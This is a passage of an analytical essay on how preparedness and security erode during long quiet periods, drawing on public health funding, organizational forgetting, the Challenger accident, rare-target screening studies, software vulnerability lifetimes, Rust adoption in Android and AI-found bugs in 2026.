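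Budgets also fall because another danger looks more pressing. After September 11, federal spending per person on natural-disaster preparedness fell over three years from $1.59 to $0.53, while terrorism grants for fire departments pushed the total up to $3.55. European donors are now making a similar choice on a larger scale. From 2023 to 2026, French aid will fall by about a third, German aid by more than 36 percent and British aid by 45 percent from its recent peak, according to ISGlobal (2026). The Barcelona research institute calls this a redefinition of priorities rather than a cyclical correction.

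Other cuts are deliberate policy. The Trump administration proposed cutting the CDC's budget by about half for 2026, and Congress refused. The administration has asked for $5.5 billion in core funding for 2027, compared with $9.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), with several programs moving to other agencies. Allowing for those moves, Trust for America's Health puts the reduction at 31 percent. Administration officials want a smaller federal role, and they are unlikely to have forgotten the risk of epidemics, since they made these proposals during the country's worst measles outbreaks in decades.

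Forgetting should make budgets decline slowly. Temporary funding should end on a date set years earlier, and a policy change should bring a sudden cut soon after a change of government. The gradual decline in PHEP and HPP funding from 2002 to 2013 looks most like forgetting, though the end of set-up costs would produce much the same pattern. US Covid funding dropped after 2021 mostly because temporary funding expired, while the cuts of 2025 came mostly from policy changes. The local malaria budgets in China that fell to zero before the disease returned are a clearer example of complacency than any change in US federal funding since Covid.

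### Is the spending worth it?

Budgets should fall if they were too large to begin with. REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds whose members include Garrett Wallace Brown and David Bell, makes the most detailed case that they were. *Rational Policy Over Panic* (2024) argues that WHO, the World Bank and the G20 exaggerated the evidence that pandemics are becoming more likely. Laboratories now have far better tests, so they find outbreaks that nobody would have noticed in 1980. REPPARE also found that, excluding Covid, deaths from natural outbreaks were falling in the decade before 2020 and were small next to those from tuberculosis or malaria. The Brownstone Institute, an American organization that opposed Covid lockdowns, funded the work, which is a reason to read it closely but doesn't make the point about testing wrong.

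The group also objects to the price. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that proper preparedness would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide, including about $10.5 billion in new international funding. Health aid totaled $38.4 billion in 2025. If donors took the $10.5 billion from that budget, they would use 27 percent of it, and some of the money would come from programs that are saving lives now.

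The Monitoring Board disagrees about the trend, saying that outbreaks are becoming more frequent and more damaging. It cites the six new international health emergencies of the past decade. That count is weak evidence of a trend, because a committee decides what qualifies as such an emergency and the category has existed only since 2005.

A better reply, which doesn't depend on a rising trend, is that most of the harm from epidemics comes from a few enormous ones, so a calculation that leaves out Covid leaves out most of what preparedness is for. WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If something that bad happens once every 50 years, it kills about 300,000 people a year on average, about half of the 610,000 malaria killed in 2024. On deaths alone, then, REPPARE has a fair case for putting malaria first.

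The economic comparison favors preparedness. The International Monetary Fund estimated in early 2022 that Covid would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. Spread over 50 years, that is $276 billion a year. Preparedness at $31.1 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented 11 percent of the loss. REPPARE objects that lockdowns and other responses caused much of the damage. If only half the loss is counted, the break-even point rises to about 23 percent, which still sounds possible. But nobody knows what share of a pandemic's cost this kind of spending prevents, and the dispute depends more on that share than on how often outbreaks occur.

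Neither REPPARE's averages nor those in the reply can be used to estimate the chance of a deliberate pandemic, because no one is known to have started one. People who want to harden the world against engineered pathogens are asking governments to pay for protection against something with no known precedent, which is a harder request than any of the budgets above.

### Does less money mean less protection?

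A public health agency can lose capacity even when its budget holds steady. Congress kept the CDC's budget flat at about $9.1 billion for 2026, but by May the agency had lost around 3,600 workers, or 28 percent of its staff, since the end of fiscal 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). Local health departments also can't count on receiving the money budgeted for them. In March 2025 HHS announced it was taking back about $11.4 billion of Covid-era CDC grants, most of it for disease tracking and laboratories, and courts protected only the states that sued and the District of Columbia. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, says everyone who runs a health department now understands that money in a funding document may not stay there. A department that doubts its grant will arrive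 may not hire, even if the money eventually comes.

Capability can also survive a budget cut, at least for a while. A laboratory that bought its equipment in 2004 doesn't lose it when the grant shrinks, and staff can learn to do the same job for less. So hospitals aren't necessarily two-thirds less ready after a two-thirds fall in funding.

How ready states and cities are for a public health emergency is mostly unknown. Congress put almost $900 million into the two federal readiness programs in 2024. GAO, the federal audit office, examined them for Congress in *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) and found that, after more than twenty years, they still don't adequately track whether states and cities could respond effectively to an emergency (Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026)).

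Published scores don't settle whether a state or country is prepared. McKillop and colleagues grade the states on ten indicators, including accreditation, flu vaccination and whether the public health laboratory has a plan for a surge in testing. A state can have such a plan and still lack the people to carry it out. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness in October 2019, a few months before the country began one of the deadliest Covid epidemics in the rich world. The index may have measured the laboratories and plans correctly, but it gave too little weight to whether leaders would use them and whether the public would cooperate.

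On one measure, the world's response to outbreaks has become slower. Covid vaccines took 17 months to reach poor countries. According to the Monitoring Board, mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected countries such as Congo, even though a vaccine already existed at the start of the outbreak. Rich countries had less to fear from mpox, so the delay may reflect a lack of urgency more than a loss of capability. The Board tracks 90 indicators of this kind, but its mandate ends this year, and it has asked governments to create a permanent monitor to replace it.

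## What do organizations lose when nothing goes wrong for years?

An organization can keep its budget and staff through years without an incident and still get worse at its job. Its people may lose skills they never use, grow comfortable with risks that once worried them, or miss a danger because it almost never appears. Researchers have studied all three problems, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

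### Skill that nobody uses

The most precise numbers come from a Lockheed factory in California, which built 250 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labor hours for each one. Aircraft makers expect these hours to fall as workers gain practice, and at first they did. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first plane. The hours then rose and were still high in 1980.

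Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, explained the reversal by supposing that a factory's experience wears away. In his model, experience E changes each month according to

E this month = δ × E last month + planes finished last month

and doubling E cuts the labor needed for a plane by 35 to 40 percent. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96. A factory therefore keeps about 61 percent of its experience from one year to the next, and has to replace the rest by building more planes. If it built nothing for a year, the next plane would take roughly 36 to 43 percent more labor.

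Experience behaves like the stock of software flaws in the earlier model, except that having more of it is better. At a steady rate of production, it settles at 25 months' worth of output, because 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. If output halves permanently, experience eventually halves too, and each plane takes 54 to 67 percent more labor. So a team that seldom practices will be less skilled than a busy one, however many years it has existed.

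Benkard checked other explanations, including a 1977 strike, which came too early and was too brief to account for the pattern. Allowing for forgetting explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the standard learning model could not. He also found that only about 70 percent of the workers' experience carried over to a later, shorter version of the same plane.

The evidence that organizations forget is fairly strong, but estimates of the speed vary. Benkard studied a single factory, where a union contract let senior workers move into vacant jobs, so one vacancy could move up to ten people. He also couldn't tell how much of the loss came from people forgetting and how much from people leaving. Linda Argote and colleagues had already found faster forgetting in wartime shipyards than Benkard did in his factory. Peter Thompson later reworked the shipyard evidence and found much slower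 forgetting. *Learning‐by‐Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) treats forgetting as important in a variety of industries. People who hand their work to AI systems may lose skill similarly.

A factory that stops production completely can lose the knowledge of how to make its product. In the 1980s the US nuclear weapons complex made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The complex stopped production in the 1990s and dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a program to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or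 left.

NNSA considered but rejected an easier substitute, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. Its own review of an earlier warhead program had warned that this assumption is often wrong. The new plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the final batches had problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late, at an extra cost of $69 million. That included $23 million to develop the substitute after all and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

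The Los Alamos laboratory published its own account in 2009. Most of the original workers were no longer available, so staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. But the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which the modern plant's cleaning removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records and help from those workers might not have revealed the problem.

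Sources disagree about how much of the delay came from lost skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that GAO's findings show bad management rather than missing expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that NNSA only needed to give the work some emphasis. GAO's account supports them in part. NNSA had recognized the risk in 2000 and planned for it, then moved money away from the pilot line and let the new plant fall behind schedule. GAO thought NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its plan. But NNSA needed the plan only because it had lost the skill. The agency says that it has since solved the problems and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

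Fogbank is only one case, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Relearning the process also cost relatively little, a little over 2 percent of the W76 program's estimated cost in 2009. Meanwhile, the Navy could keep its old warheads at sea for another year and replace some aging parts. A country that had forgotten how to make a vaccine or a filter would have to relearn it during an epidemic.

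### Risks that come to seem normal

People can also lose their caution while keeping their skills. The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They calculated how much damage a ring could survive and concluded that there was plenty of margin. Similar and sometimes worse damage appeared on later flights, and the engineers came to accept it as normal. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven people on board died.

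The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People accept a departure from what they expected because nothing bad followed, then use it as the standard for judging the next one. Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, documenting the damage, reporting it and approving each flight through the official process. Many people had assumed instead that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the launch schedule. Her account has a harder time explaining why, the night before the launch, managers at the company that made the boosters overruled their own engineers, who had argued against flying in the cold.

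A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger was lost on the space shuttle program's 25th flight. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights were too few to show which estimate was more accurate.

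In 2003 a piece of foam from Columbia's fuel tank punched a hole in its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. NASA's design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most flights with good camera footage, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit but did not get them. The investigation board, which heard evidence from Vaughan, concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

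The two accidents make Vaughan's idea plausible, but they happened at the same agency, and investigators studied both knowing how they ended. Engineers have to accept some anomalies to fly at all, and few books cover the organizations that accepted one and turned out to be right. Writers have since applied the idea to hospitals and oil rigs, but usually by looking back from an accident, which can illustrate the idea but not test it.

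In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) used the two shuttle accidents to build a theory and then tested it in another industry. In their theory, a serious error pushes an organization toward safety and away from goals such as efficiency or new products. As the effect weakens with time, they argue, those goals return and lead to the next error.

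UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study of all 146 companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Forty-eight of them had a serious error in those years, meaning they withdrew a drug for safety reasons, were refused approval for a new drug, or had to add a prominent warning to a label. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new trials. This extra caution later declined. Polidoro says that no company in the sample ever focused equally on safety and innovation.

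These measures could have changed for other reasons. A regulator may have required the extra trials. A company that has just lost a drug may have less money for research, and so apply for fewer patents until its finances recover. Polidoro, in *Never Again… Until Next Time*, says complacency is the most common cause of forgetting, ahead of staff turnover, reorganizations and new bosses. Counts of patents and trials can't easily separate these causes, so that claim deserves less confidence than the finding that caution fades. The main follow-up, *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* (2024), doesn't retest that finding. It assumes the cycle exists and explores how it might work, for example when a company responds slowly to an error.

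If Haunschild and colleagues are right that organizations renew their caution mainly after serious errors, a defense-dominant world would have trouble staying cautious, because it would have very few such errors.

### Missing what almost never appears

Guards can miss a rare danger even if they have forgotten nothing and still take it seriously. Psychologists can study this in the laboratory, where they control how often a target appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In the last condition, each person searched 2,000 pictures, of which 20 contained a tool. Researchers call the higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence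 effect.

Part of the effect is reasonable. Suppose an X-ray shows a shape that is 20 times as likely if the bag contains a gun as if it doesn't. The chance that the bag contains a gun is 95 percent if half of all bags do, but 17 percent if one in a hundred does. Someone who minded false alarms and misses equally would flag the bag in the first case and let it through in the second. An airport should mind misses far more than false alarms, since opening a bag takes only a minute or two.

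But people also look less carefully. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that when targets are rare, searchers decide sooner that nothing is there and look directly at fewer of the objects in each picture. They find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

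People miss targets more often when targets are rare, and this is the best-replicated finding about how quiet years affect people. Laboratories have found the effect with letters, road hazards, X-rays of baggage and medical images, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no such effect even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. In some experiments, people knew they had seen the target but had already pressed the wrong button out of habit. Letting them correct their last answer removed the effect, but this did not work with realistic X-rays of luggage.

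*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of US airport screeners and concludes that people miss rare targets even after training. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes the strongest test. The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening clinic's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent. The later session differed in other ways, since the readers knew they were in a study, but it is hard to explain the whole gap that way.

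A phone game in which players act as airport screeners and look for 78 kinds of banned item gave researchers far more data on very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), analyzed millions of these searches and found that the rarer an item was, the more often players missed it. Players spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of these amateur players may never have learned what the rarest items looked like, but the same would be true of real guards. A serious attack on a hardened world would also be rarer than anything in the game.

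### Planting the danger on purpose

If guards miss threats because threats are rare, an obvious remedy is to show them more threats. Airport X-ray machines can add an image of a gun or a bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag and then show the screener whether he caught it. In the 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave screeners five sets of bags to check, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. Screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and they kept some of the improvement in the fifth, when threats were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

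Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a 2007 attempt to cure the low-prevalence effect in seven ways, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and the bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that adding test cases did no better than having two people read each mammogram. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide from a British security research center, warns that planted images may not look real enough to convince screeners that threats have become more common. A January 2026 study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, still describes the effect as stubborn.

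Even if planted tests don't make screeners better at spotting threats, they measure the strength of the defense directly, which a count of successful attacks can't do. If screeners find 400 of the 500 images a tester plants in a year, they stop 80 percent of such attempts, and the tester can see that rate fall long before a real attacker benefits. But the tests cover only the kinds of attack the tester thought to plant.

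### Organizations that stay alert

Some organizations seem to avoid these losses. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying why operations as complicated and dangerous as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant had so few disasters. The field they started calls these high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later wrote that these organizations share a habit of treating every small failure as a sign that something bigger may be wrong.

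Aircraft carriers are a good test of the idea that turnover destroys skill, because sailors move on every few years. The Berkeley researchers thought turnover helped, because the crew never stops training new people, and newcomers ask why things are done as they are. Anyone on deck, even the most junior sailor, can stop flight operations if they see a danger. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the US can report their own near misses confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and this reporting is one of the practices behind commercial aviation's long safety record.

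The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, seems to have kept people cautious for sixty years without the loss of a certified submarine. The Navy started it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which the program had not certified. The Navy keeps inspectors separate from the people responsible for cost and schedule, and requires documents proving that critical parts meet the standard. Its yearly training also retells the story of Thresher to people born decades after the sinking. But submarines and shipyards improved in other ways too, and the 16 earlier losses include some very early boats, so the program may not explain all of the drop.

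Critics of the high-reliability literature object that researchers chose their cases because they already had good records, so the features they found may be just as common in organizations that later had disasters. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and react quickly, some accidents are unavoidable however careful the staff are. Nancy Leveson and colleagues added that reliability isn't the same as safety, since people can perform a dangerous procedure perfectly every time.

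In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view on American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder and shot at it. Faulty wiring then set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots began moving nuclear-armed fighters toward takeoff before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that organizations often failed to learn from such incidents because the people involved had reasons to hide them or play them down, so near-miss reporting works only if people don't expect to be punished for it.

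A team that guards against something that never happens has to rely on drills to find its mistakes, unlike a crew that lands planes every day, and the drills can decay too. In August 2007 airmen at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber that then flew to Louisiana, and nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that attention to nuclear work had declined markedly since the Cold War. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers in Montana had been involved in cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used perfect scores to decide promotions, so officers shared the answers and the tests no longer showed who needed more training.

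## Do new insecure systems arrive faster than old ones are fixed?

The software that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on changes every week, whereas a missile base guards much the same things from year to year. Security staff who stay skilled and careful can still fall behind if new weaknesses appear faster than they can fix old ones.

Some new code contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use, and firms and households connect new devices that run this code. Makers stop repairing the devices after some years, though many keep working long after that. Repair work also adds flaws. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, developers with heavy workloads introduced most of the flaws studied, often during maintenance, and half of the flaws stayed unfixed for more than a year. Creating a flaw took at least four separate changes on average, so a reviewer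 checking any one of them might have seen nothing wrong.

### Does code get safer with age?

If a program has a fixed number of flaws, the remaining ones should become harder to find as people remove them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of discovery and mostly didn't find one. For three of the four operating systems he studied, he could not rule out a constant rate. If the rate is constant, there are so many flaws that years of patching barely reduce their number, and much of the effort is wasted.

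Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They collected the 140 flaws that people reported in the seven and a half years after the May 1998 release, then searched old source code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. Eighty-seven were already there in 1998. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, so the old code did seem to be getting safer, but slowly. Half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and a statistical model suggested that about a third of the original flaws, some 40, were still undiscovered at the end.

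OpenBSD is a favorable case because its developers care so much about security. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect waning interest. New code also kept adding flaws. The encryption software added in the next version had 33 reported flaws per million lines of new code, about four times as many as the original code. Features meant to improve security can be a source of reported flaws too, perhaps because they attract more attention from people looking for flaws.

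*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became safer, but the study found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The gains seem to come mainly from repair, so they depend on repairs continuing.

The best measurement of how long security flaws survive comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), in which Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues studied 5,914 fixed flaws in eleven open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated when each flaw entered the code from the ages of the lines that the fix changed, and checked the method against 1,171 flaws whose origin was known. The average flaw lasted about four years. The average was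 about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL.

An average of four years means that developers removed roughly a quarter of the flaws each year, which happens to match the repair rate after the budget cut in the earlier model of a stock of flaws. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the study could count only flaws that somebody eventually found, and it measured the time until developers published a fix, not until users installed it.

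The average age of the flaws being fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this is more likely because developers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them, while the code as a whole got older, than because developers had caught up with new flaws and were working through the old ones. If they had caught up, the distribution of flaw ages should have changed shape, and it didn't. In some projects, though, the flaws aged more slowly than the code around them, which suggests that the oldest parts had few flaws left to find.

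Around 2016, many open-source projects adopted modern fuzzing, which automatically tests a program by feeding it unexpected input until it misbehaves. In Linux, the lifetimes of the flaws that fuzzing catches best did not noticeably change. One researcher reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and then a different team with a new tool found more in code that was already heavily tested. Fuzzing still removes many bugs, most of which never enter the public vulnerability lists that the study used to measure lifetimes.

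### Changing only the new code

Google's Android team reduced the inflow of new memory flaws by changing the languages it used for new code. Around 2019 it began writing new parts of the phone operating system in memory-safe languages, chiefly Rust, while leaving most of the old C and C++ code in place. Google (2024) reported that memory flaws, the kind these languages rule out, fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. The number of memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024).

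This worked without rewriting the old code, most of which was still unsafe, because most flaws sit in new or recently changed code. If flaws have an average lifetime of L years, the share still present after t years is exp(−t/L). Google's figure for L is about 2.5 years, so code untouched for five years has exp(−2), or about 14 percent, of its original flaws. With the four-year average from the open-source projects, it would have about 30 percent. The old code therefore grows safer as long as people keep finding and fixing its flaws, and the new code in Rust adds hardly any new ones.

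The switch to Rust probably doesn't explain all of the drop in Android's memory flaws, which fell by 84 percent in five years. With L at 2.5 years, they would have fallen by 86 percent if the team had stopped writing unsafe code entirely at the start. But in 2024 Google's developers were still adding about as much C++ to Android as Rust. Google says the results beat its simulation and suggests that its work on making the old code safer may have helped.

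The gains are also limited to memory-safety flaws. Rust does not prevent other kinds, such as a missing check on whether a user is allowed to read a file. If the 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 were 76 percent of Android's total, it had about 70 flaws of other kinds that year. The same calculation gives about 114 for 2024. Android's code also grew, and if it doubled every six years, as Google's simulation assumes, the number of other flaws per line of code stayed roughly level.

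*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory flaws had fallen below 20 percent of Android's total for the first time. Android by then had about 5 million lines of Rust, and the team had found one memory flaw in them, before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code. But even if there were ten, the rate would be 2 per million lines, still 500 times lower.

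Rust also saved the developers time, which may be the most useful finding for a world trying to stay defended. Reviewers spent about 25 percent less time on changes written in Rust than on changes in C++, and the team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, though he works on the project and the comparison was not an experiment. If he is right, programmers have a reason to keep using Rust even if they have forgotten the attacks that made it seem necessary. Patching has no such advantage, because it only adds work for whoever does it.

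Other parts of the industry have moved more slowly. In 2024 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that more than half of critical open-source projects were written in memory-unsafe languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Google had offered many of these projects free fuzzing, which helped them find and fix more than 8,800 flaws. Even so, Google (2024) now puts most of its effort into preventing flaws. It is also extending the Android approach to other old systems. After its researchers showed that an attacker could take over a Pixel phone's modem from the internet, Google added a Rust component to the next modem and left the rest of the old code unchanged, according to Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026).

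### Code written by AI

Android's success depends on new code being safer than old code, and AI now writes a growing share of new code. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, on 89 programming tasks in which a well-known kind of flaw was possible. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. In BaxBench (2025), a test in which AI models write the server side of web applications, researchers could exploit about half of the programs that worked correctly.

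*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) used more realistic tasks. It tested AI agents, which can read and edit a whole project, on 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. One agent wrote code that worked for 61 percent of the requests, but code that both worked and was secure for only about 10 percent of them.

These high rates don't show that AI writes worse code than people do. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* selected those 200 requests because human programmers had introduced a flaw when carrying them out, so the human failure rate was 100 percent by design. *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) compared 58 students who wrote a program in C with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant introduced serious flaws at most 10 percent more often. But students are not professional developers, the task was small, and newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies.

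The amount of code may matter more than its quality. If AI's code has as many flaws per line as human code, but firms produce twice as much code, flaws arrive twice as fast. People who couldn't program before can now build and publish an application in an afternoon, and many of them won't know how to fix it later, or that they should. But AI can also make it easier to write in Rust, which prevents most memory-safety flaws. No study has yet measured the net effect on the flaws that reach users, so it is too early to say whether AI is making software less secure.

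### More reports than people to read them

The system defenders rely on to learn about flaws is short of money and staff. The CVE program gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number, so that everybody can refer to it the same way. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the program with money from CISA. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it by eleven months. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, then adds details such as how severe the flaw is and which products have it. Many firms depend on these details, through their security software, to decide what to patch.

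The CVE program published about 29,000 flaws in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. NIST's analysts fell far behind in early 2024 and never fully caught up. They processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but that still wasn't enough. A team of fixed size falls further behind each year if even slightly more work arrives than it can do. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every entry and gave priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and to those in government or critical software.

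The growing number of CVE entries doesn't prove that software is getting worse. More people are looking for flaws, more organizations now issue CVE numbers, and in 2024 the Linux kernel's developers began giving them to a large share of their ordinary bug fixes.

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that companies build their products on. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should, and traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping the tool's one overworked maintainer, until the maintainer trusted Jia Tan to publish new versions.

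AI has added to the volunteers' work. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026 he ended its cash rewards for reported flaws, after a stream of plausible but false reports written with AI. In 2025, fewer than one report in twenty had described a real flaw. By spring 2026 he said that many of the reports were good, but that their large number was a new problem.

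### The flaws that AI found in 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic said one of its models had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In April it said a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Developers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of them by then. One flaw, in OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years despite inspection by some of the most careful developers in the world. It entered the code at about the time Ozment and Schechter's study begins.

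Anthropic sells these models, and outsiders couldn't check most of the flaws while the details were still secret. The 1 percent figure also dates from soon after the discoveries. Anthropic had people confirm the flaws before reporting them, to avoid swamping volunteer maintainers, who had therefore not yet heard of many. Still, a machine can now find flaws much faster than people can confirm and repair them.

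Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fared better. It fixed 22 flaws that an earlier Anthropic model had found, and then in April released a version of the browser that fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla argued that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can at last hope to find them all. This is close to Buterin's claim that developers who run a superhuman bug-finder before release will leave no bugs for attackers to find.

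The claim that the supply of flaws will run out is true of a program that never changes. Firefox changes constantly, so its developers would have to search every new version and keep removing the flaws they found. The 22 flaws found by the earlier model might have looked like most of what was left in Firefox, but a better model found 271 more within a couple of months. The Linux USB code showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Finding no more flaws may only mean that the current tool has reached its limit, and an attacker with a better one could still succeed.

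A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. If AI shortened the life of the average flaw from four years to six months, the stock of flaws would shrink to an eighth even if programmers wrote as many as before. Attackers would have far fewer flaws to choose from and less time to use each one. Mozilla could come close to this because it pays engineers to write fixes and sends them to users automatically. A volunteer who receives fifty genuine reports in a week can't keep up, and will be worse off if attackers have the same AI.

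### Devices that nobody will fix

Once a maker stops supporting a device, nobody fixes its flaws or adds new ones, but the danger grows as people gradually discover the flaws it already has. If they find them at the pace measured in the open-source projects, within about three years they will have found half of the flaws that will ever be discovered.

In November 2026 the security company SonicWall told customers to replace its sixth-generation firewalls at once, because it would no longer patch them, however severe the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *SonicWall urges customers to replace Gen 6 firewalls now* (2026), the company explained that when a flaw affects several generations, the fix for the newer ones shows attackers where to look in the old ones. SonicWall sells the replacements, but its reasoning is sound. The company also cited a 2025 Verizon study in which 22 percent of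 the breaches that began with an exploited flaw came through devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, up from 3 percent a year earlier.

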